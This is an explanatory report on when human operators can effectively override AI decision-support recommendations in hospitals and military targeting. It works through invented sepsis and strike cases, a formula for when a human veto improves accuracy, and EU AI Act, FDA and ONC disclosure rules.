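# Overriding and Disclosing AI Recommendations in Medicine and Military Command

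## What it takes to override an AI recommendation

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, ranking or alert and leaves the formal decision to that person. Hospitals use these systems to read scans, check prescriptions and watch for patients who are getting worse. Armed forces use them to identify friendly and enemy forces, route units and allocate supplies, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). The operator is the person who receives the output and decides, such as a physician, nurse, targeting officer or commander. Overriding the system means rejecting, changing or stopping what it recommends or is about to do. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems and rely on the operator to step in when the output is wrong.

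Two invented cases illustrate this. In the first, a junior doctor is covering a surgical ward at two in the morning. A program that reads the electronic records flags a 70-year-old man, who had a hip operation two days ago, as a probable case of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The program recommends antibiotics within the hour. Its alert is based on a fast pulse, falling blood pressure and a raised white cell count. The man is actually bleeding into the hip, and patients who bleed after surgery can have the same readings. A nurse has seen his wound drain filling with blood, but nobody has entered that in the record.

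In the military case, a program uses drone video, phone intercepts and vehicle movements to nominate buildings as enemy command posts, and a targeting officer is reviewing the queue. One three-storey building ranks near the top, but the enemy staff left it three days ago and several families have since moved in. The newest video shows washing on the roof, but the phone data behind the ranking is a week old.

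Both recommendations are wrong, and in both cases the information that would expose the mistake is readily available. Part of the difficulty is that both programs may well be right most of the time.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. It places the dividing line between two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next the human has a limited time to veto.

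The two differ in what happens if the operator leaves the room. If the building's nomination waits for the officer's signature, she is in the loop, and there is no strike while she is away. If the nomination passes to the strike planners after ten minutes unless she objects, she is on the loop, and it goes ahead without her. Inaction is not always safe, because a patient with sepsis gets no antibiotics while the program waits for a doctor to approve them.

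One system can involve both arrangements. The sepsis program sends alerts without anyone's approval, but antibiotics require the doctor's order, so the doctor is in the loop for the treatment and at most on the loop for the alert. The labels are also loose in military use. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, points out that the phrase is common in discussions of human control but absent from formal British and American doctrine. A label can also overstate how much control a person has. Human Rights Watch counts some weapons with a human on the loop as effectively out-of-the-loop weapons, which select and attack targets without human input, because the supervision is so limited.

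### Formal and effective override

The difference between formal and effective override matters more in both cases. An operator has a formal override if she has the authority and the means to reject the output, and an effective one if she also has the time, information, skill and freedom to reject it when it is wrong. The doctor can dismiss the sepsis alert and the officer can decline the nomination, so both have a formal override, but either may lack an effective one.

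Baum and Laux observe that a human in the loop may provide no oversight, as when someone must click "approve" on every decision but does so without real judgment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about reviewers in general, whose approval becomes largely formal once they lack usable evidence, time, authority or a means of changing the outcome.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the job. The third condition is easy to overlook. Someone with the authority, knowledge and right intentions may still be unable to pay attention after hours of watching an uneventful screen.

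### The steps of an override

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. Within that loop, to override a single recommendation, the operator has to notice it, doubt it, check it against other information, choose an alternative, and have that choice take effect in time.

To override a recommendation, a person has to notice it. A doctor may miss an alert because it is one of forty on the screen or because she is with another patient. She may also see the output but not recognize it as a recommendation. If the order form opens with an antibiotic already ticked, she may sign it as routine. Similarly, an officer may see a red symbol on a map, next to symbols for roads and rivers, and read "command post" as a fact about the building when it is a program's guess.

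**Doubt.** The doctor's alert looks plausible, since infection is a familiar danger after surgery and the readings fit. The officer has approved thirty nominations this week and has heard of no mistakes. Under these conditions people are prone to automation bias, which means relying on automated advice, or the lack of it, more than its accuracy warrants. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an early definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues serving as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable program may give a wrong answer with high confidence when it meets a kind of case missing from its training data, leaving a busy clinician with no cue to look further. Programs that write in sentences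 could make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies it found tested this.

People can also err by rejecting automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called algorithm aversion. After a month of false alarms, a doctor may dismiss every alert, including a correct one for a patient with sepsis.

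To check the alert, the doctor needs information that the program did not already use. Rereading the pulse, blood pressure and white cell count won't help, because the alert was based on them. The nurse's remark about the drain and a blood test for anemia would both be independent checks, but the nurse may be on a break, and the test may take longer than the hour the program allows. The officer can open the latest video, unless another unit holds it. If the officer asks an analyst who has already seen the ranking, the analyst may only repeat it.

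Overriding a recommendation also takes skill, and an operator who has relied on automation for years may lose the ability to do the task unaided (deskilling). Baum and Laux raise a subtler possibility, using the example of a hospital early-warning system. After long use, a clinician may have absorbed the system's way of assessing risk, so that even her disagreements draw on it and her check is less independent than it feels.

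To override a recommendation, a person has to choose an alternative. A doctor who doubts that a patient has sepsis has to conclude that the patient is bleeding, for example, and call the surgeon. If she can't name another cause, she may give the antibiotics anyway because they seem like the cautious option. The officer can keep watching, ask for more intelligence or refuse, but each is harder if her commander counts approved targets per shift. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the requirements of oversight that the person knows they may override the AI and that doing so won't harm their career.

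**An override must take effect in time.** A correct decision can still come too late or have no effect. The doctor may cancel the antibiotics but fail to reach the surgeon by phone, or the alert may fire again after the shift change and lead a colleague to restart the order. The officer may object in the ninth minute, but the planners proceed while her message sits in an inbox. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which everyone ignores the person's actions by default. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it.

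An override needs all five steps, so small weaknesses compound. Suppose each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have. All five then succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the operator fails to correct roughly four in ten wrong recommendations. Perfecting any one step would raise the success rate only to about 66%.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

The discussion so far has assumed that the recommendation is wrong. Sometimes it will be right, and in either case the operator may or may not follow it, which gives four outcomes. The table uses the names that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work on reliance.

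| | Operator follows the recommendation | Operator rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct adherence: the patient has sepsis and gets antibiotics | Detrimental overriding: the patient has sepsis and the doctor withholds antibiotics |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Detrimental adherence: the patient is bleeding and the doctor treats him for sepsis | Corrective overriding: the patient is bleeding and the doctor calls the surgeon |

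The number of overrides alone is little guide to whether they were correct. Two doctors might each receive 100 sepsis alerts, 20 of them false, and each reject 20. If one rejects the 20 false alerts, she is right all 100 times. If the other rejects 20 true alerts and accepts all the false ones, he is right only 60 times, fewer than the 80 he would get by accepting every alert. Overriding can therefore lower accuracy even when the system makes many mistakes.

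The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a stricter definition, which requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The word "likely" matters because the operator doesn't know, when deciding, whether the advice is right. If a doctor has good evidence for following an alert that turns out to be wrong, her decision falls in the table's cell for detrimental adherence, even though her reliance was well calibrated.

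Detrimental adherence takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the doctor treats the bleeding man for sepsis or the officer approves the building. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. The doctor would have made an omission error if the man had been developing sepsis, the program had given no alert, and the doctor had taken that as reassurance. The officer would have made one if the program had marked no protected sites and the officer had therefore not looked for a clinic next door. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* examines both forms with software that checks drug orders and sometimes issues a false alert or misses a real danger.

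Omission errors make the first step of an override especially hard because there is no message to notice. The operator has to look for problems unprompted, and is less likely to do so when the system was bought so that people wouldn't have to.

### What disclosure could do for the operator and the patient

Three kinds of disclosure might help with these steps. Source disclosure means telling someone that a recommendation or message came from an AI. Basis disclosure means telling them which inputs and reasons produced it. Reliability disclosure means telling them how often the system is right, in general or in similar cases.

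Source disclosure mostly affects whether people notice that a recommendation came from an AI. If the doctor reads "probable sepsis" in the record, she could take it for a colleague's conclusion after an examination. She would treat it differently if she knew that a program had written it without anyone seeing the patient. Similarly, the officer may not know whether a person or a program put the red symbol on the display.

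Basis disclosure could prompt doubt, but it is most useful for checking. The doctor could see from a list of the inputs behind the alert that the program had no information about the drain, and the officer could see from a date beside the phone intercepts which part of the evidence was out of date. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanations of a particular decision or patient from explanations of the model's design and overall performance in their review of medical systems, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*. Only the first kind could point the doctor to the drain.

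Knowing how reliable a program is helps the operator decide how much to doubt it and what to check when time is short. Suppose half of a program's sepsis alerts are correct, but only one in ten are correct for patients just out of surgery. If an alert came up for one of these patients, the overall figure would leave the doctor undecided, but the figure for surgical patients would lead her to examine the patient. A confidence score on the screen doesn't necessarily disclose reliability. A score of 90% is informative only if about nine in ten outputs with that score prove correct, and a program may show the same score on an unfamiliar case where that no longer holds.

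None of the three helps much with the last step. The officer may know where the nomination came from, what it is based on and how often such nominations fail, but her objection can still reach the planners too late.

Patients use disclosure for other purposes. The man on the ward can consent to the treatment, refuse it, or ask questions, such as whether the doctor has examined him herself and agrees with the alert. Knowing that an AI was involved may matter to him for that reason alone, even though he can't compare his white cell count with his blood loss and nobody expects him to correct the program. The doctor needs her information in the minutes before she decides, whereas the hospital could tell a patient about its software at admission, or afterwards if he was too ill to take it in. The families in the building are as exposed to the decision as the patient is, but nobody will ask for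 their consent.

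## When a human veto improves decisions, in theory

Suppose two hospitals buy the same sepsis program. One acts on every recommendation, and the other lets a doctor reject any of them. Her veto improves accuracy only if her rejections correct more mistakes than they cause, and a short formula shows when that happens.

### The accuracy condition

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is right. The doctor rejects wrong recommendations at rate r and right ones at rate w. After rejecting a wrong one, she chooses correctly at rate c. Assume each case has a single right answer, so rejecting a right recommendation always produces a mistake.

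The first hospital's accuracy is p. In the second, the doctor corrects a share rc of the wrong recommendations, which make up 1 − p of the total, and spoils a share w of the right ones. The veto therefore changes accuracy by

(1 − p)rc − pw.

In the table below, r is 0.5 and c is 0.8, so she rejects half the wrong recommendations and puts four-fifths of those right.

| AI is right (p) | Doctor rejects right advice (w) | Gain from corrected errors | Loss from rejected right advice | Change in accuracy |
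|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 4 points | 9 points | −5 points |
| 90% | 2% | 4 points | 1.8 points | +2.2 points |
| 60% | 10% | 16 points | 6 points | +10 points |

In the first row, 900 of every 1,000 recommendations are right. The doctor corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones but rejects 90 of the right ones, which leaves 850 correct decisions instead of 900. Her veto lowers accuracy even though she is five times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one.

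The veto helps only if rc/w exceeds p/(1 − p), the odds that the AI is right. Those odds are 1.5 to 1 at 60% accuracy, 9 to 1 at 90% and 99 to 1 at 99%. With r and c as in the table, the doctor must therefore reject fewer than about 27% of right recommendations at 60% accuracy, 4.4% at 90% and 0.4% at 99%. A more accurate AI leaves her fewer errors to catch and more right recommendations to reject by mistake, so she has to be more selective. That is hard because r and w tend to move together. If she demands stronger evidence before rejecting an alert, she will reject fewer right alerts but also let more wrong ones through.

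*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people AI advice with having a second, independent person break the tie when the first disagrees with the AI. People who received advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong. But the tiebreak method was more accurate overall, because the AI was right 77% of the time and people seldom gave up a wrong view when the advice was correct.

The formula compares the veto with automatic acceptance, but a hospital also wants doctors using the AI to do better than doctors working alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, prove a related result about yes-or-no decisions. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person always keeps an answer they agree on, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when the AI is wrong in more than half the cases where the person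 overrules it.

Campagner and colleagues also examined seven data sets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a program's answer (a simulated program in five of the seven) and then made a final decision. In three, clinicians with the program's advice were more accurate than either the clinicians or the program alone, and in those three the clinicians had initially been more accurate than the program. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong program can keep clinicians from correcting its errors, which they call a "dominance trap". But their counts are at least as much evidence that clinicians reject good advice too often. In the study of knee scans, radiologists kept 202 correct first readings against wrong advice and gave up only 21, but they also kept 238 mistaken readings against right advice.

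An operator can choose to question only certain kinds of case. Suppose the program's 90% average covers two groups of patients. Routine patients make up nine-tenths of the total, and the program is right about them 95% of the time. The rest are just out of surgery, and the program is right about them 45% of the time. If the doctor in the first row uses her veto only on the surgical patients, and her rates stay the same, the hospital gains about 1.75 points instead of losing 5. To do this, she needs to be told how reliable the program is for each group.

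### Weighting errors by harm

The formula counts an unnecessary course of antibiotics and a fatal bleed as one mistake each. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a more general criterion for choosing between a person and a machine, which combines the probability and seriousness of each kind of error with how often failures occur. For the veto, let H be the harm the operator prevents by correcting a wrong recommendation and K the harm she causes by rejecting a right one. The veto reduces expected harm when (1 − p)rcH is greater than pwK. With the values in the table's first row, H must be more than 2.25 times K.

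A veto that lowers accuracy can still reduce total harm if it prevents rare catastrophes. Suppose the targeting officer reviews 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are right, 95 point to empty buildings and five point to buildings full of families. Count a lost target or a wasted strike as one unit of harm and a strike on families as 100. At the rates in the first row, she rejects 90 right nominations, which adds 90 units of harm. She also catches 38 of the ordinary errors and two of the catastrophic ones, which prevents 238 units. Accuracy falls by five percentage points, but total harm falls by 148 units.

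This result depends on a moral judgment, the weight of 100, and on the assumption that she catches catastrophic errors as often as ordinary ones. If she missed all five catastrophic errors, her veto would add 52 units of harm. She has to stop about one in ten of them to break even, and her record on ordinary errors may not predict whether she will. Washing on a roof is easy to see if someone looks, but it is harder to recognize a residential building that resembles a headquarters from the air.

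The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) derives one for deciding whether to take a donated kidney out of the normal allocation sequence. The threshold probability is 1/(1 + β), where β is how many times worse one mistake is than the opposite mistake. Applied to a veto, this means that an operator with a sound alternative should reject advice once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + β), where β is how many times more harmful it is to follow wrong advice than to reject right advice. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If following wrong advice is nine times worse, the threshold is 10%, so she should sometimes reject advice that is probably right. An auditor who counted her mistakes without weighing their harm would conclude that she was rejecting too much.

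### Where a useful veto comes from

An operator can reject wrong advice much more often than right advice if she knows something the system doesn't. Psychologists call this a "broken leg" case, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give a medical version. A program estimates the risk of a treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available, but the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. They add that every case is unusual in some way, so an operator who departs from the advice at every difference will lose the benefit of an accurate system.

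Some evidence from the courts fits this account. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of why some judges outperformed others. The researchers added details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, to a model that predicted the judges' decisions. The model's predictions improved for the stronger judges and worsened for the weaker ones. The stronger judges may have been using relevant facts, while the weaker ones were responding to something else.

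Shared information causes a different problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats AI advice as independent evidence even though it rests partly on facts the person already knows. For example, a doctor might put the chance of sepsis at 50%, then raise it to 75% because a high white cell count triples the odds. If an alert based on the same count leads her to triple the odds again, she reaches 90% with no new evidence. In the model, the net value of the advice is what it adds to the person's knowledge minus a penalty for misusing it. A weak system that overlaps moderately with the person's knowledge can leave them worse off than having no system.

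A human veto can also help when the human and the AI have the same information but make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared panels of three people with AI models on questions about AI safety. The panels were right 62.5% of the time, and one of the models, Sonnet, was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the items the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78%. In practice, methods for choosing between the two sets of answers were only slightly more accurate than the better set alone. The share of cases in which only the human is right limits how much a veto can improve accuracy, and the operator still has to recognize those cases.

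### When there is too little time to check

The rate r falls when a check takes longer than the decision allows. Suppose the doctor in the table's second row can finish checking in only 40% of cases. If she accepts every alert she can't check, r and w both drop to 40% of their old values and her gain shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.9. If she still rejects 2% of right alerts on a hunch, only r drops, and the gain becomes a loss of 0.2 points. The formula also leaves out the harm to patients with sepsis who wait for antibiotics while she checks.

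Deferring to a machine under time pressure can be sensible. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit lowered clinicians' unaided accuracy and AI advice restored it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a more extreme case. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

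### Bainbridge's ironies

So far r, w and c have been fixed numbers. But in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make operators worse at the work it leaves them. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. The operator then mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

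People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. When operators have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual, but their skills have faded from disuse. They also lack a feel for the state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get one.

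A further difficulty is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That seems right where the operator can only repeat the computer's calculation, but it is too strong in the case of the hip patient. The nurse who saw his drain filling with blood only needs to be right about this patient, even if the program is better at diagnosing sepsis in general. The half-hour limit also applies less well to a doctor on a busy ward, who isn't staring at a dial all night, than to an officer on the loop who watches nominations pass and rarely has reason to object.

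Bainbridge suggested giving operators some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical, and designing machines that fail obviously. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Her last irony was that the most successful systems may need the most operator training. The accuracy condition supports the same conclusion, since an operator overseeing a system that is right 99% of the time must be very selective about overriding it but has few errors to learn from.

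*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's criticism to her own field. It argues that human factors specialists treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their training schemes and procedures would work without people who adapt.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applied a similar argument to lawmakers. Green surveyed 41 policy documents and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, and when they override advice, they tend to make decisions worse. American judges, for instance, often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises detention rates. In an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, described in *Man and machine*, participants who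 saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

The second flaw follows from the first. If a rule permits a faulty system as long as a person oversees it, the oversight requirement makes the system look safe without making it safe, and shifts blame for its failures down to the overseer. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigation, though the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

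Green finds the same confusion in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that can never change a sentence is useless, and if it can change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to be used that way.

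A Michigan program for detecting unemployment fraud supports Green's argument, even though human review seems to have helped there. Crootof and colleagues recount an audit that found 93% of the program's unreviewed accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed, but the accuracy condition predicts a large improvement for a system this bad. Even with review, the system should not have been accusing anyone. The state settled a lawsuit by promising human involvement in every fraud finding.

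Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it, but doesn't propose removing the human. The first flaw is empirical, and Green cites one exception, an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many erroneous risk scores. The second flaw would remain even with perfect overseers, because they would only make an unjust surveillance program run better.

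### Reasons for a veto apart from accuracy

One reply to Green is that human oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, and correcting errors is one of them.

A human veto can also preserve accountability. A patient's family can hold a doctor responsible in a way that they can't hold a program responsible, but only if the doctor can effectively override the program. Otherwise she becomes what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and Green's second flaw applies again. Sterz and colleagues also tie effective oversight to moral responsibility, but they see the main aim of oversight as reducing risk, which is closer to the harm-weighted condition than to the accuracy condition.

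Contestability means that the person affected can ask for reasons and dispute them. A doctor can explain why she accepted an alert and listen to the patient's objection, but if she doesn't understand the alert, her explanation will be a rationalization. Contestability doesn't always require a veto before the decision, since an appeal afterward may be enough. Green objects that appeals place the burden on people who have already been harmed and may lack the means to appeal. The families in the misidentified building could not appeal after the strike, so any objection on their behalf had to come before it.

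The third reason for a human veto is to protect against rare events, such as an autopilot putting an aircraft into a dive. Green's evidence is about everyday overrides, so it barely applies here. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is a more serious objection. Reserving the veto for gross failures might avoid both problems. An officer who stops the queue only when forty nominations appear in a single street makes a much easier judgment than one who second-guesses each building, and she will rarely reject good advice.

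### What the formula leaves out

The values of r and w can change as operators learn. A doctor who hears what happened to her patients can become more selective about when to override, but a targeting officer may never find out who was in a targeted building. Developers can also learn from overrides, and a veto that lowers accuracy this month might expose a fault whose correction raises p the next. But in the model of Amin and colleagues, acting on the AI alone eventually becomes the better choice if the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

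The formula also leaves out pressure on the operator, such as the heavy caseloads that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* links to rubber-stamping. Legal liability may add to this pressure. Crootof and colleagues cite an argument by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that once medical systems perform well enough, following their recommendations will become the standard of care, and a doctor who overrides one could be liable for the result.

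A commander who wants more targets per shift has a similar effect on the officer, who then rejects fewer nominations of every kind. If her vetoes had been lowering accuracy, accuracy will rise, and the commander may conclude that the pressure works, even though it also makes her less likely to reject a strike on a building full of families.

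## What official rules require for override and for informing operators

Green wanted government agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. The main official rules for AI in medicine and war usually require only that a person can reject an output, or that someone supplies information about the system. They seldom require anyone to find out whether either measure improves decisions.

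### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, usually the company that builds the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a hospital buys the sepsis program, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The doctor on the ward is neither, so the Act affects her mainly through what it requires of the vendor and the hospital.

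Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. That might oblige the vendor to reveal that few of its alerts are right for patients just out of surgery. But the vendor must give this information to the hospital, not to the doctor, who might never read the manual.

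Article 14 covers override. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
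- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 requires much more than a formal override. Awareness of automation bias could help the doctor doubt an alert, and the stop button is meant to let her decision take effect. But the article doesn't mention the time she needs to check an alert, and only one provision calls for an independent check. That provision covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

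Article 14's clause on automation bias also offers limited protection, because a doctor who knows about the bias can still approve an alert uncritically after seeing dozens in one night. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes how responsibility for the problem is divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the hospital, as the deployer, decides how many patients the doctor covers and how many alerts she sees. Article 14 has no equivalent clause on algorithm aversion.

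Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The hospital must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A generous reading of "authority" and "support" would protect a junior doctor whose consultant dislikes overrides. The article doesn't specify what the training should contain or how to check whether it worked. The logs might show how often doctors rejected alerts, but Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to compare those rejections with patient outcomes.

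None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with days to spare. The National Law Review reports that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The new schedule covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and those sections contain all three articles. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the two new dates:

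- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage;
- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The sepsis program would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date. The rules for it could change again before then. The European Commission will be able to limit the AI Act's application where another law has similar requirements for AI, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

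One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so a standard could still supply what Article 14 lacks, such as a test of whether users catch planted errors. For now the hospital has a much vaguer duty. According to Data Protection Report, providers and deployers must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems.

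These requirements do not extend to a military targeting officer, because Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Act still covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes.

### Independent review in the FDA's guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical software that legally counts as a device and may require clearance or approval before it goes on sale. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

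Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, lists four criteria that software must meet to avoid device regulation. Criterion 1 excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. Criterion 2 requires the software to work from medical information, such as single test results and clinical guidelines. Criterion 3 requires it to support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it. Criterion 4, which concerns override, requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation.

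For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the inputs, how the algorithm works, what data the developers used and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also point out relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data. These recommendations combine basis disclosure with reliability disclosure, and they are more specific than Article 13 about what clinicians should be told. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests starting with the facts that matter most for the decision.

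However, Criterion 4 only helps determine whether software is regulated as a device, and it doesn't give doctors a right to this information. A vendor that discloses too little can still sell the program if it meets the requirements for devices. The guidance isn't legally binding, and developers may find other ways to make independent review possible.

Software for time-sensitive decisions can be regulated as a device no matter how much it discloses. The FDA doesn't consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can avoid FDA oversight, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program that recommends giving antibiotics within the hour would very likely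 be regulated too.

The FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026, replacing the 2022 version on January 6 and then replacing that revision on January 29. In 2022 the agency had discussed automation bias and time-critical decisions under Criterion 3, as signs that software was directing the professional's judgment. It now discusses both under Criterion 4, as obstacles to independent review. According to the National Law Review, the January 6 text still put time-critical software outside Criterion 3 in at least one place, perhaps by oversight.

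Moving the time limit seems to have little practical effect. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is the same, and that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

A change in how the FDA treats single recommendations may matter more. The 2022 guidance warned that automation bias was more likely when software gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The current version drops that warning from its discussion of the bias. Software that gives one specific output still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic for the professional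 to consider. This spares doctors lists padded with implausible alternatives, but the developer has to judge in advance that only one option is sensible, and a program would get that wrong for the hip patient.

### The model card from HTI-1 to HTI-5

A second American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), went further on disclosure and then reversed course. ONC certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare pays less to eligible hospitals and clinicians that don't use certified systems. When ONC's parent department, HHS (2023), announced the rule known as HTI-1, it said certified products were used by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

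HTI-1 appeared in the Federal Register on 9 January 2024. It required certified systems to give users a standard set of facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools their developers supplied. These facts included each tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data, inputs and outside validation. ONC later called the set a "model card", and others have compared it to a nutrition label. The rule also required developers to manage the tools' risks. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* counts 31 required attributes. It comes from a Duke University team whose earlier label, first written for a sepsis model, influenced the rule.

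Less than a year after that deadline, ONC proposed to drop the requirement. The proposal, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter opposing the change, quotes ONC's four reasons:

- Most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information, and no public evidence showed that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it.
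- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared, and no published research showed that the cards had helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well.
- Technology companies outside the certification program sold similar AI without having to provide cards.
- Dropping the requirement would reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation.

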